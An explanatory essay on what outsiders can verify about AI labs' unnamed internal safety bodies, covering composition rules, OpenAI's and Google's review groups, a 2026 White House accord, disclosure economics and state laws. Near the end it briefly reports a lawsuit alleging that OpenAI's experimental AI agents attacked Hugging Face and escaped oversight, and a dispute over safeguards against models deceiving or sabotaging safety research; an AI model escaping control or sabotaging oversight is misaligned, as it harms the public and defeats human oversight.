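# What outsiders can verify about an AI lab's internal safety body when its members are not named

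## What a composition rule says and what it leaves out

Labs that develop the most capable AI models often have a standing group that reviews the safety or ethics of those models. Such a safety body may examine a model before release, advise the directors, or take reports from worried employees. Some labs name its members, while others publish only a composition rule, which states what kinds of people must sit on the body, for example "at least two experts from outside the company".

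A composition rule is more useful to journalists, regulators, investors and auditors than no statement at all, because it commits the lab to something. But without names they cannot look up the members, and the rule covers only a small part of what determines whether the body can affect a decision.

### The forms a safety body takes

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices a company faces when it creates such a board. It distinguishes internal boards, whose members are employees, from external boards, which are legally separate from the company and deal with it by contract. Committees of directors and looser panels of advisers bring the number of common forms to four.

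A staff committee consists of employees who usually do this work on top of their main job. One example is Microsoft's Aether Committee, which advises the company's leadership on AI. Another is the Institutional Review Committee at DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London. The committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Employees know whom to ask and can find things out easily. But Schuett and colleagues point out that senior management can disband an internal board at will, the company does not have to follow the board's decisions, and board members have little protection if they argue for something unwelcome.

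A committee of the board of directors, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, has more authority because directors can replace senior executives. But directors mostly work part-time and rely on what management tells them. Labs generally publish the names of their directors, so a board committee seldom has unnamed members.

Some companies set up a separate legal entity. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay up on Facebook and Instagram, works through two. Meta pays money into a trust, which funds a limited liability company that contracts with the board's members. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board that could make binding decisions. The worst legal consequence for a company that ignores a binding decision is liability for breach of contract.

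An outside advisory council is a lighter arrangement, in which academics and other experts meet a few times a year to give advice. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board like this, with eleven members and two official meetings a year. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended.

A lab's published wording does not always make clear whether an internal body oversees or merely advises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the safety policies of twelve AI companies, gives Google DeepMind 10% for oversight from outside the board of directors. The company had mentioned "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to its policy, but had not specified which of these roles they have.

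Schuett and colleagues group the design choices under five headings: the body's responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, how it makes decisions and whether those decisions are binding, and its resources. Under membership, they ask how members join, how they leave, how many there are, what characteristics they have, how much time they give and what they are paid. A typical composition rule covers only the members' characteristics and perhaps their number. So a lab could fill its safety body with distinguished outsiders and follow its composition rule, even if the chief executive appoints and dismisses them, they meet twice a year, and they see only what management selects.

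### Four claims and three grades

A lab that writes "our independent safety committee reviews every major model before release" is claiming that the committee exists, that its members are independent, that it has the power to review models, and that it reviews every major one before release. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

Axon had given its board an advisory role, and the board's members were publicly known experts. But in 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Verifying the membership list a month earlier would not have shown whether Axon would ask for the members' advice on an important decision.

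Each claim can also rest on better or worse support, and three grades are enough to sort them:

- A claim is *stated* when only the lab vouches for it.
- It is *checkable* when public evidence could show it to be false.
- It is *confirmed* when someone independent, with access to the relevant people or records, has tested it.

If a lab names a professor as a member of its safety body, the claim is checkable because the professor can deny it. If the lab says only that "a professor of computer science" is a member, outsiders can't rule out all of the thousands of candidates, so the claim is only stated. A leak could in principle expose any false statement, but that possibility doesn't make a claim checkable, because there has to be something an outsider can look up. A checkable claim may also be false, since perhaps nobody has checked it.

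Each grade applies to a single claim, so a body can have different grades for different claims. Confirmation also goes out of date, so an auditor who saw the membership list in March cannot vouch for the membership in September.

### Reading a rule by its worst case

The quickest way to see what a composition rule is worth is to picture the worst committee that would still satisfy it.

A lab could say that its safety body "includes external experts" if it had only one or two outside members. An external member is someone the lab does not employ, so they could be a former executive or a consultant who earns most of their income from the lab. Readers also can't tell from the rule how large the body is. Microsoft's committee had 20 members when Schuett and colleagues compared several boards, and one outsider among 20 would have 5% of the votes. That outsider might have no vote at all, since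 some boards include members who advise but cannot vote.

"At least a third of members are independent" excludes much more. An independent member has no tie of money, career or friendship to the lab's management that could sway their judgment, which rules out a consultant to the lab and probably a former executive. A body of 20 would need seven such members. But the rule still permits a body of three with one independent member, and it lets people who work for the chief executive hold all the other seats. What the rule excludes also depends heavily on how the lab defines "independent", which may be broader or narrower than the definition given here.

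This reading is deliberately uncharitable because it assumes the worst committee the rule allows. Most labs presumably appoint a better one, and a lab may word its rule loosely for practical reasons, such as not wanting to break it every time someone resigns. A weak rule is therefore poor evidence of a weak committee. But readers need evidence beyond the published statement to conclude that the committee is better than the rule requires.

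### One board without names and one with them

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, DeepMind's founders made the sale conditional on an ethics board. Two years later Shead (2016), a reporter at Business Insider, found that both companies refused to say who was on it. That December, Nature World News (2016) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind founder, had said he wanted to name the members but still had not done so. In October 2017, Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) reported that the members and the subjects they discussed were still unknown.

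The public eventually learned about DeepMind's ethics board from unnamed sources. Five years after Google bought DeepMind, Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to a person familiar with the deal, the agreement gave the board control over DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do intellectual work at least as well as a human, if the company ever built one. Another source told Hodson that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement.

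If these sources were right, the board had far more power than most people would have guessed, and some of its members came from the company it was meant to govern. Including the founders made sense because the agreement was meant to stop Google from taking sole control of the technology, but their presence was a much weaker check on DeepMind itself. In May 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had ended talks about greater independence for DeepMind, and that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The statement "an ethics board oversees DeepMind" could describe either board.

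Google, by contrast, named the eight members of its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019. Its announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), also described their careers and promised four meetings that year and a published summary of the discussions. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

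Outsiders and employees immediately scrutinized the list of members. Fortune (2019) reported an open letter in which Google employees called for James's removal over views they described as anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant, citing several tweets. Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 people outside Google signed the letter, according to Common Dreams (2019). Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, announced his resignation on Twitter. Google closed the council on April 4, about a week after announcing it, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

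The council never met. In *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) recalled that she and the other members were to spend a whole day of their first meeting testing a draft policy on face recognition. That day was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them. Of the four claims, the names let outsiders check the one about composition within hours. The council could only advise Google, and nobody found out whether Google would have followed its advice.

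Publishing names does not seem to be what ended the council. Schuett and colleagues blame the choice of members, and other boards with public members lasted longer. Axon's, for example, operated for three years before the dispute over drones. The DeepMind board faced no such campaign, but its survival is little evidence in its favour, because outsiders could not tell what it did.

### Why labs withhold names, and what is lost

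A lab can give good reasons for withholding names. People who rule on contested products may be harassed, and an engineer on a staff committee did not expect to become a public figure when taking the job. Members may see test results for unreleased models, which makes them targets for foreign intelligence services, and lobbyists may try to influence their decisions. Members may also speak more freely if outsiders don't know they took part.

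These reasons for withholding names do not apply equally to every member. A professor who advises companies and lists those posts on a CV would lose little privacy by being named. The argument that anonymity protects candour is weaker than it looks, because a lab can publish names without publishing who said what, and the managers who are best placed to punish an employee for dissent already know the names. The danger from spies seems to me the hardest reason to dismiss, at least for members who handle security-sensitive findings.

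Against this, an outsider who has no names loses three kinds of check. The first concerns ties. The LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about DeepMind, quotes his account of a gathering at Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which the reviewer identifies as a meeting of DeepMind's safety board. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans and then, as Mallaby tells it, used what they had heard to help start a rival, OpenAI. OpenAI announced its founding and its backers in December 2015. With a public list of who attended DeepMind's safety meetings, any reader could have spotted the conflict that day. (The episode also makes it hard to say when the board began, since Silicon Republic dates its first meeting to early 2016.)

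Expertise is also harder to judge when members are not named. Readers of Google's announcement could look up the eight members' careers and decide whether the council knew enough about, say, face recognition. When a lab says only that the body's members are "leading experts", readers have to rely on the lab's judgment of who qualifies.

A composition rule also leaves out turnover, the omission that gets the least attention. Resignation is one of the few means of pressure open to a body without legal power, and it works because the public can see it. When nine known experts resigned together from Axon's board, it made news. If unnamed members of a lab's safety body resigned, they would first have to prove that they had belonged to it, possibly in breach of a confidentiality agreement. The lab could then replace them with more pliable people from the same professions and still comply with the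 composition rule.

A lab could make its claim about the body's composition checkable by publishing the list of members or by letting an auditor inspect it in confidence. If it does neither, the claim stays at the lowest grade.

### The example committee

An invented case makes it easier to test each kind of disclosure. Suppose a lab publishes the following rule for its safety body, and no names:

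- The committee has nine members, at least three of them external.
- Five members make a quorum, the smallest attendance at which a decision is valid, and a majority of those present decides.
- The committee may block the release of a model. This is a veto, whereas an advisory body could only object.
- The chief executive may override a block, that is, set it aside, by giving written reasons.
- The committee reports to the chief executive, with a copy to the board of directors.
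- It meets every quarter and keeps minutes, a written record of who attended, what the members decided and how the votes fell.

This example committee's rule is more specific than "appropriate corporate governance bodies", since it includes numbers and gives the committee a real power. But it still allows a weaker check than a casual reader would picture. When only five members attend, three votes, a third of the full committee, are enough for a decision; a majority of all nine members would be five. The three external members need not be independent. The lab has not said who appoints or can remove members, or what counts as a release, so the committee might never consider a model that the lab's own staff use for months before any customer sees it.

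## What AI companies now publish about their safety bodies

The example committee's rule fits in six short lines. A real lab spreads the same information over several documents, written at different times for different readers, so an outsider has to piece the rule together.

### Collecting and dating the documents

Four kinds of document are worth collecting for each lab:

- The safety framework is the policy in which a lab sets out which dangers it tests its models for and who decides what to do about the results. It usually has the fullest account of the safety body, often in an appendix.
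- A model report, also called a system card or model card, comes out with a new model. It may show whether the safety body did what the framework promised.
- Governance pages and announcements on the lab's website are often the first place where a new body appears.
- Securities filings help with directors. A US company whose shares trade on a stock exchange files a proxy statement every year, which lists the directors and the board committees they sit on. It rarely helps with a committee of staff.

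OpenAI's two safety policies show why the date of each document matters. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy, is marked version 2 and dated 15 April 2025 on its first page. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) introduced this second policy on 28 May 2026, it added that the older one "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, so readers need both.

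Version 2 of the older policy may also have been replaced, so readers may want to check for a successor before quoting it. In that version, OpenAI wrote that it had no model with "Critical" capabilities, the higher of its two danger levels, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, one of its upcoming models.

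Companies also change which documents their websites feature. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' web pages, found that by 19 August OpenAI had replaced the April 2025 framework featured on its safety page with newer material. A policy that is no longer linked may still be in force, but it is harder to find, so saving a dated copy of everything is useful. Alerts from a tracking service need checking, because the policy itself may not have changed. When ConductAtlas flagged the page for the Frontier Governance Framework on 2 September, only the list of featured articles had changed.

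The next step is to copy out every sentence about the safety body and sort them by topic: who sits on it, whether any members come from outside the lab, what it can do, whom it reports to, what records the lab publishes, and which members the lab names.

OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may opt to get independent expert opinion" on the evidence it receives. The company cannot break this commitment, because "may" also allows the group never to ask an expert. OpenAI's promise of outside testing is similarly loose, since it applies only if the company thinks a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The statement that OpenAI "will document" the group's decisions is firmer, because the company would break it by keeping no record, but only someone inside could check whether the record exists.

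### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an "internal, cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders", reviews the company's models for the most severe risks before release. The framework does not include the members' names or number. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members and the chair and can reappoint members after their one-year terms. OpenAI expects the chair to rotate but does not specify how often.

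Every model that the framework covers first goes through automated tests, and the group receives the results in a Capabilities Report. The group then either decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or asks for deeper tests. In biology, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological threat. If a model crosses a threshold, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm and the protections against each. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the protections work, or recommend stronger protections or different conditions of release.

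Leadership then makes the decision. It can reject the group's recommendation or decide without the group's participation. OpenAI states in the framework's appendix that the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse leadership's decisions and oversees them through its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2024) publicly named the committee's first members.

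On paper, the group makes the final decision on two questions, although the appendix also reserves "all final decisions" to leadership. The group approves the threat models, which are accounts of how an AI system could cause severe harm, and decides doubtful cases about whether the framework covers a model. The second power is considerable because a model outside the framework does not go through the review at all.

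Someone who read only a short description could easily overestimate the group's authority. In an update for the February 2025 Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had established the group "to provide structured oversight and decision making". OpenAI adds in the same sentence that the group makes recommendations to leadership, but discloses only in the framework's appendix that leadership can proceed without those recommendations.

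OpenAI's description would allow a weaker group than the example committee, even if both had nine members. The example committee needs at least three votes to make a decision, but the chair of OpenAI's group makes "any final decisions needed" and so could recommend release over the objections of the other eight members. Leadership could also replace all nine members within a year by not reappointing them.

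OpenAI does better on records, because it promises to document the reports the group receives, the group's decision and its reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits on highly sensitive information. An employee could therefore find out that leadership had released a model against the group's advice. The framework also lets any employee raise concerns about a possible violation.

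OpenAI promises the public less. For major releases, it says it will publish test results, its reasoning for the decision and any other context that was "decisive", but it may redact or summarise all of this. It does not separately promise to publish the group's recommendation, so readers would learn that leadership had overruled the group only if OpenAI thought the disagreement decisive enough to mention. Such statements may also reveal little about who made which judgments. In the sentence of its August Astra announcement that gives the conclusion, OpenAI credits test results and "expert assessments" without saying whose assessments they were.

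OpenAI's two policies also leave some doubt about which risks its Safety Advisory Group reviews. The Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI moved persuasion out of it in version 2. The Frontier Governance Framework also covers harmful manipulation and the loss of human control over a model. In that policy, OpenAI commits to justifying in writing why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, informed by recommendations from the group and external experts, "as available and appropriate". If that phrase applies only to the external experts, the group always makes recommendations, including on manipulation. If it also applies to the group, OpenAI could release a model without the group's recommendation and still comply with this policy.

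OpenAI has also announced a body whose members seem to come from outside the company. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December 2025 that the company would establish a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group to bring "experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners" into close collaboration with its teams. The short report gives no names or number of members and describes no power beyond advice. It identifies members only by their line of work, so they could include consultants to OpenAI.

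### Google's forum and councils

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the company's February account of its work on responsible AI, describes two bodies with very different jobs. One is the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, which "approves model releases". Taken literally, this gives the forum more power than OpenAI gives its Safety Advisory Group, since a body that approves releases can presumably also refuse them. Google does not say in the report who attends the forum, how they reach a decision, or who could overrule them.

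The word "forum" could mean a standing committee with fixed members and a vote, or a regular meeting of whichever managers are responsible for the next launch. In the second case, "the forum approved the release" would mean little more than "the company decided to release it".

The other body is the AGI Futures Council, made up of members of Google's senior management and Alphabet's board. It gives the board and management "perspectives and recommendations" about the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence. Its subjects include technical safety and security, scientific "moonshots", and how to spread the benefits of the technology. The council may help the board and management think ahead, but it is unlikely to act as an independent check on either because its members come from those two groups.

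The composition rule for this council is easier to test than most. Alphabet has few directors and publishes their names, so a journalist could ask each one whether they sit on the council. If they all denied it, Google's description would be false. Outsiders can't check the part about senior managers this way, because they have no complete list of people who count as senior. The rule also doesn't guarantee that the council includes an outsider. Alphabet's directors have long included Google's founders and its chief executive, and a council with no other directors could satisfy the description.

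Google DeepMind named the leaders of two other bodies in an April 2025 post about preparing for AGI. It said that its co-founder Shane Legg leads an AGI Safety Council, which recommends safety measures. It also said that Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior director, co-chair a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects against Google's AI principles. Outsiders can check those three claims, but they learn little about the councils' other members from them. Neither council appears in the paragraph about governance forums that Google published ten months later. Google may have reorganised them, or it may just have chosen other examples.

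Google discloses more about the outsiders who test its models than about the people who approve them. It says that it gave organisations including the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3, and that independent evaluators including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode assessed the model. Each of these organisations could contradict Google's account. Their tests are evidence about Gemini 3, but they don't show how the Launch Review forum used the results.

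The same search through frameworks, model reports, web pages and filings works for other labs, including Amazon and SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Meta's Frontier AI Framework are good places to start, since OpenAI acknowledges both as influences on its own framework. For Microsoft, a reader can start with the Aether Committee and check whether its role and size have changed. A lab may have a safety body even if one of these documents doesn't mention it.

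### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a political agreement that gives outsiders a common set of promises to look for at the six companies. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). News reports also use the document's other title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

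*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page accord that creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord calls for each company to have controls on its models during training and use, and for three groups to oversee those controls. An internal team checks that the controls work and that any faults get fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes a separate assessment. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other two and makes sure the company deals with the problems they find.

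That design depends heavily on what "independent" means. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) follows the accord's wording closely and includes no definition of the term and no requirement to name anyone. The text Trump posted on his Truth Social account would confirm whether the accord itself includes either. Without a definition, a company could call an auditor independent even if the auditor earned most of its revenue from that company. For directors, a publicly traded company could use its stock exchange's test of independence, while a private company could write its own.

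Relying on auditors raises a further difficulty, because outsiders who can't judge the auditors are trusting one unknown group of people in place of another. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, Desai (2026) describes a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and so has a commercial interest in stricter standards for auditors, but the question is still fair.

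The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company has committed to. By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

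Of these five commitments, only the roadmap involves an announcement. On 1 January anyone will be able to check whether each company has published its roadmap. Companies could keep or break the other four commitments without the public knowing. If a company says it has hired an auditor, outsiders can check the claim only once the company names the firm.

The timetable's wording is also weaker than the headlines suggest. A company must hire its auditor by the end of December, but Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. A company whose board committee has not met by the end of January can still say that it aimed to hold a meeting. The internal team's job seems to have changed. In September, it was to check that the company's controls were working as intended. The new wording, "monitor model safety", sounds more like operating the controls, and a lab could arguably meet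 that commitment by renaming its existing safety team.

Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the accord puts a board committee at the top of the oversight structure, so outsiders should be able to look up the committee's members once a company says which directors sit on it. The internal team may well become another group of unnamed employees.

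### The disclosures side by side

The table compares these bodies with the example committee. "Not given" means the descriptions above do not settle the point, and these entries have no grade because there is no claim to grade.

| Body | Composition rule | External members | Power | Reports to | Records published | Names published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Leaders from across the company, one-year terms (stated) | None (stated) | Recommends; leadership can decide without it (stated) | Chief executive or designee (stated) | Reasons for major releases, possibly redacted (checkable) | None in the framework |
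| OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council | Cyber defenders and security practitioners (stated) | Implied (stated) | Advises (stated) | Works with OpenAI's teams (stated) | Not given | Not given |
| Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Not given | Not given | Approves model releases (stated) | Not given | Model cards and other reports on models (checkable) | Not given |
| Google's AGI Futures Council | Senior managers (stated) and Alphabet directors (checkable) | Not given | Recommends (stated) | Board and management (stated) | Not given | Not given |
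| Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, April 2025 | Not given | Not given | Recommends safety measures (stated) | Not given | Not given | Leader only (checkable) |
| Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, April 2025 | Internal review group (stated) | Not given | Reviews projects (stated) | Not given | Not given | Co-chairs only (checkable) |
| Internal team under the accord | Employees (stated) | None (stated) | Checks controls (stated) | Board committee (stated) | Not given | Not given |
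| Board committee under the accord | Independent directors (checkable once named) | Depends on the meaning of "independent" | Oversees the controls and audits (stated) | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Example committee (invented) | Nine members (stated) | At least three (stated) | Can block a release; chief executive can override (stated) | Chief executive, with a copy to the board (stated) | None; minutes stay internal | None |

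Most of the graded entries rest on the company's word alone. Outsiders can check the entries about directors, a few named chairs, and documents that the company has promised to publish. None of these would let an outsider check a body's power over a release, which is the claim that matters most when a lab is in a hurry. Companies also don't disclose more about the more powerful bodies. Google's Launch Review forum has the strongest stated power of the real bodies, but Google has published almost nothing about who sits on it.

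No entry is graded "confirmed". The auditors that the six companies are due to hire could change that, but only if their contracts let them look beyond the technical controls. They can test whether a model's safeguards work without checking who attended the meeting that approved its release.

Outside scorecards can help readers find gaps like these across many companies, but a score based on a written policy doesn't show whether the company follows it. In their 2025 study of twelve companies' safety policies, Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind a low mark for its vague reference to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". This is a useful criticism of the policy, but Google DeepMind could earn a better mark by adding a sentence about the bodies' role, without changing how they work.

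The example committee would probably do well on such a scorecard because its rule includes numbers, a quorum, a veto and a reporting line, but it would get the same score even if it had never met.

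## What it costs a lab to publish a false rule or break a true one

A lab could write the example committee's six-line rule in an afternoon, even if the committee didn't exist. How much a reader should trust the rule depends on what would happen to the lab if the rule were false, which varies with where the lab publishes it.

### Why a free statement tells readers little

Suppose half of all labs have a committee like the one in the example, and readers know this but cannot tell which labs do. If labs can publish the rule without expense or risk, both kinds will publish it, because it makes any lab look better. A reader who sees the rule still has to put the chance of a real committee at 50%. Economists call such a statement cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can carry some information when speaker and listener want similar things.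 But a lab in a hurry to release a model and a regulator who may want to delay it often want different things.

A penalty for lying makes a published rule better evidence of a real committee, because the penalty falls on labs that have no committee. Suppose 50 of every 100 labs have a committee and all 50 publish the rule. If the penalty deterred four in five of the other labs, 10 would still publish it falsely, and a reader could put the chance that a lab publishing the rule has a real committee at 83%.

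The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the fine. Say that three external experts would cost a lab $300,000 a year, and that the lab could save the money by pretending to have them. Against a fine of $1 million, the lie pays unless the chance of detection is above 30%. Publishing names pushes that chance close to certainty. Without names it may be a few percent. (The sum leaves out damage to the lab's reputation, which could easily cost a large company more than the fine.)

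### When silence is bad news

A lab that withholds names has not lied, so readers must interpret its silence. The standard answer comes from two 1981 papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. In both, a seller knows a fact about a product and can prove it at no cost. The seller may stay silent but cannot lie, and buyers know the seller has this information.

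Suppose four labs each have a nine-member safety body, with zero, one, two and three independent members respectively. Publishing the names would prove how many members are independent. If no lab publishes, readers assume that each body has the average, 1.5. The lab with three publishes to show that it has more than that. The average among the remaining labs then drops to 1, which gives the lab with two a reason to publish, and then the lab with one. Only the lab with none stays silent, so readers can infer that its body has no independent members.

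Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, assumed that disclosing does some harm to the discloser and found that the chain then stops partway. Suppose naming members harms a lab as much as if readers lowered their estimate of its independent members by 1.2. The lab with three still publishes, because doing so raises readers' estimate by 1.5. The lab with two would raise it by only 1, so it stays silent along with the two weaker labs. Readers can then infer from silence only that the body has fewer than three independent members. The greater the harm from disclosing, the more labs with decent committees stay silent along with those that have bad ones.

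Labs that withhold names are closer to Verrecchia's case, in which disclosure does harm, because naming members can expose them to harassment and espionage. Silence is therefore weak evidence of a poor committee, though it is stronger evidence where naming members would do little harm. Verrecchia's model also assumes that disclosure harms every firm equally. If the best committees include the people foreign spies would most like to find, a lab could even be silent because its committee is good.

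Readers also tend to be too trusting of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a game in which one player saw a secret number and could reveal it or stay silent. The other players guessed too high when the number was withheld, so players with low numbers benefited from hiding them.

### Who can act on a broken rule

The table sorts the places where a lab might publish a composition rule by who could punish a breach.

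| Where the rule appears | Who can act | On what grounds | What it can cost | Does vague wording escape? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | State attorneys general; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Deceiving consumers | In California, up to $2,500 per violation | Usually |
| Safety framework, United States | Attorneys general of California and, from January 2027, New York | Breaking the framework, or lying about following it | Up to $1 million per violation; in New York, up to $3 million for later ones | Often |
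| Safety framework, European Union | European Commission | Failing duties under the AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Less easily, since the Commission can demand details |
| Corporate charter | Shareholders | Acting against the charter | A court order, sometimes damages | Often |
| Share prospectus | Investors; the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Materially false or misleading statements | Investors' losses, plus fines | Yes, if it states only an aim |
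| Agreement with a state attorney general | That attorney general | Breaking the terms | A court order; OpenAI's agreement with California sets no fine | Depends on who interprets the terms |
| FTC order | The FTC and the Justice Department | Breaking the order | Fines that add up per violation; Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion | Seldom |

Even a blog post carries some legal risk, because general consumer law covers ordinary public statements. In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office sued OpenAI over an attack that July by the company's experimental AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that the agents had escaped.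 The caption cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Florida had sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive practices law, accusing it of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe.

Both suits are about danger to the public. A suit over a false statement about who sits on a committee would be harder to win, since few people choose a chatbot because of who is on the committee. "Our committee includes leading experts" is also close to an opinion, which is difficult to prove false. Nobody has grounds to sue over a breach of the White House accord, because its promises are only "morally binding."

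### Safety frameworks in California and New York

A lab takes on more risk when it puts the same sentence in a safety framework. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. These companies must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, and the ninth is "instituting internal governance practices" to ensure it carries out the rest.

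That phrase doesn't require a lab to have a safety body or to list its members. (The same act does set a composition rule for a public computing consortium. It must have 14 members, including four from universities and similar institutions and three from labour organisations, and the act names the officials who appoint them.) But a lab that chooses to put a composition rule in its framework is legally required to follow it. If the example committee's rule appeared there and the lab let the number of external members fall to two, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

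SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI system escaping control. The ban would probably cover a false claim that outside experts review a model's potential for biological weapons, but not one about an ethics panel on biased hiring tools. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

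A California State Assembly analysis from September 2025 lists that exemption among the last changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In the earlier calculation, where a lab saved $300,000 by pretending to have three experts, a $10 million fine would have deterred the lie with a 3% chance of detection, while a $1 million fine requires a 30% chance.

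Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, so detecting a violation depends largely on what reaches that office. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the state. An external member of a safety body is not an employee, and legislators dropped contractors from the protections. External members who find that the published rule is false are therefore less protected than the lab's own risk staff.

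A lab may redact its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. If a framework listed members and the lab redacted their names on security grounds, an investigator could still ask for the list. A lab that never wrote the names into the framework has nothing to redact or keep under this provision. But it must still publish any material change to the framework within 30 days and justify it, which makes it harder to quietly drop a quota of external members.

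The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is similar to California's law but requires more detail. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects, including internal governance. It repeats California's ban on misleading statements, with the same good-faith exemption, and rules out private lawsuits. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

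Large developers must also file a statement with a new state office. The statement must name three contact people and, for privately held companies, everyone who owns at least 5%, but it doesn't have to name members of a safety body. That could change without a new law, because the office may consider further publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James announced on 17 November a dedicated unit to enforce the act and was still hiring for it.

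One dispute has already involved vague wording. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached the "High" level for cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the report published with the model. In such a case, a court would first have to settle what the framework meant before deciding whether OpenAI broke it. OpenAI could also cite the ambiguity as evidence that it acted in good faith.

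Penalties make a precise rule more believable, but they also make a lab's lawyers less willing to publish one. A lab that promises three external members breaks its rule if it appoints only two. OpenAI says its advisory group "may opt" to consult outside experts, so the group can consult none without breaking the rule. New York's requirement to write "in detail" would discourage such vague rules if the state enforced it.

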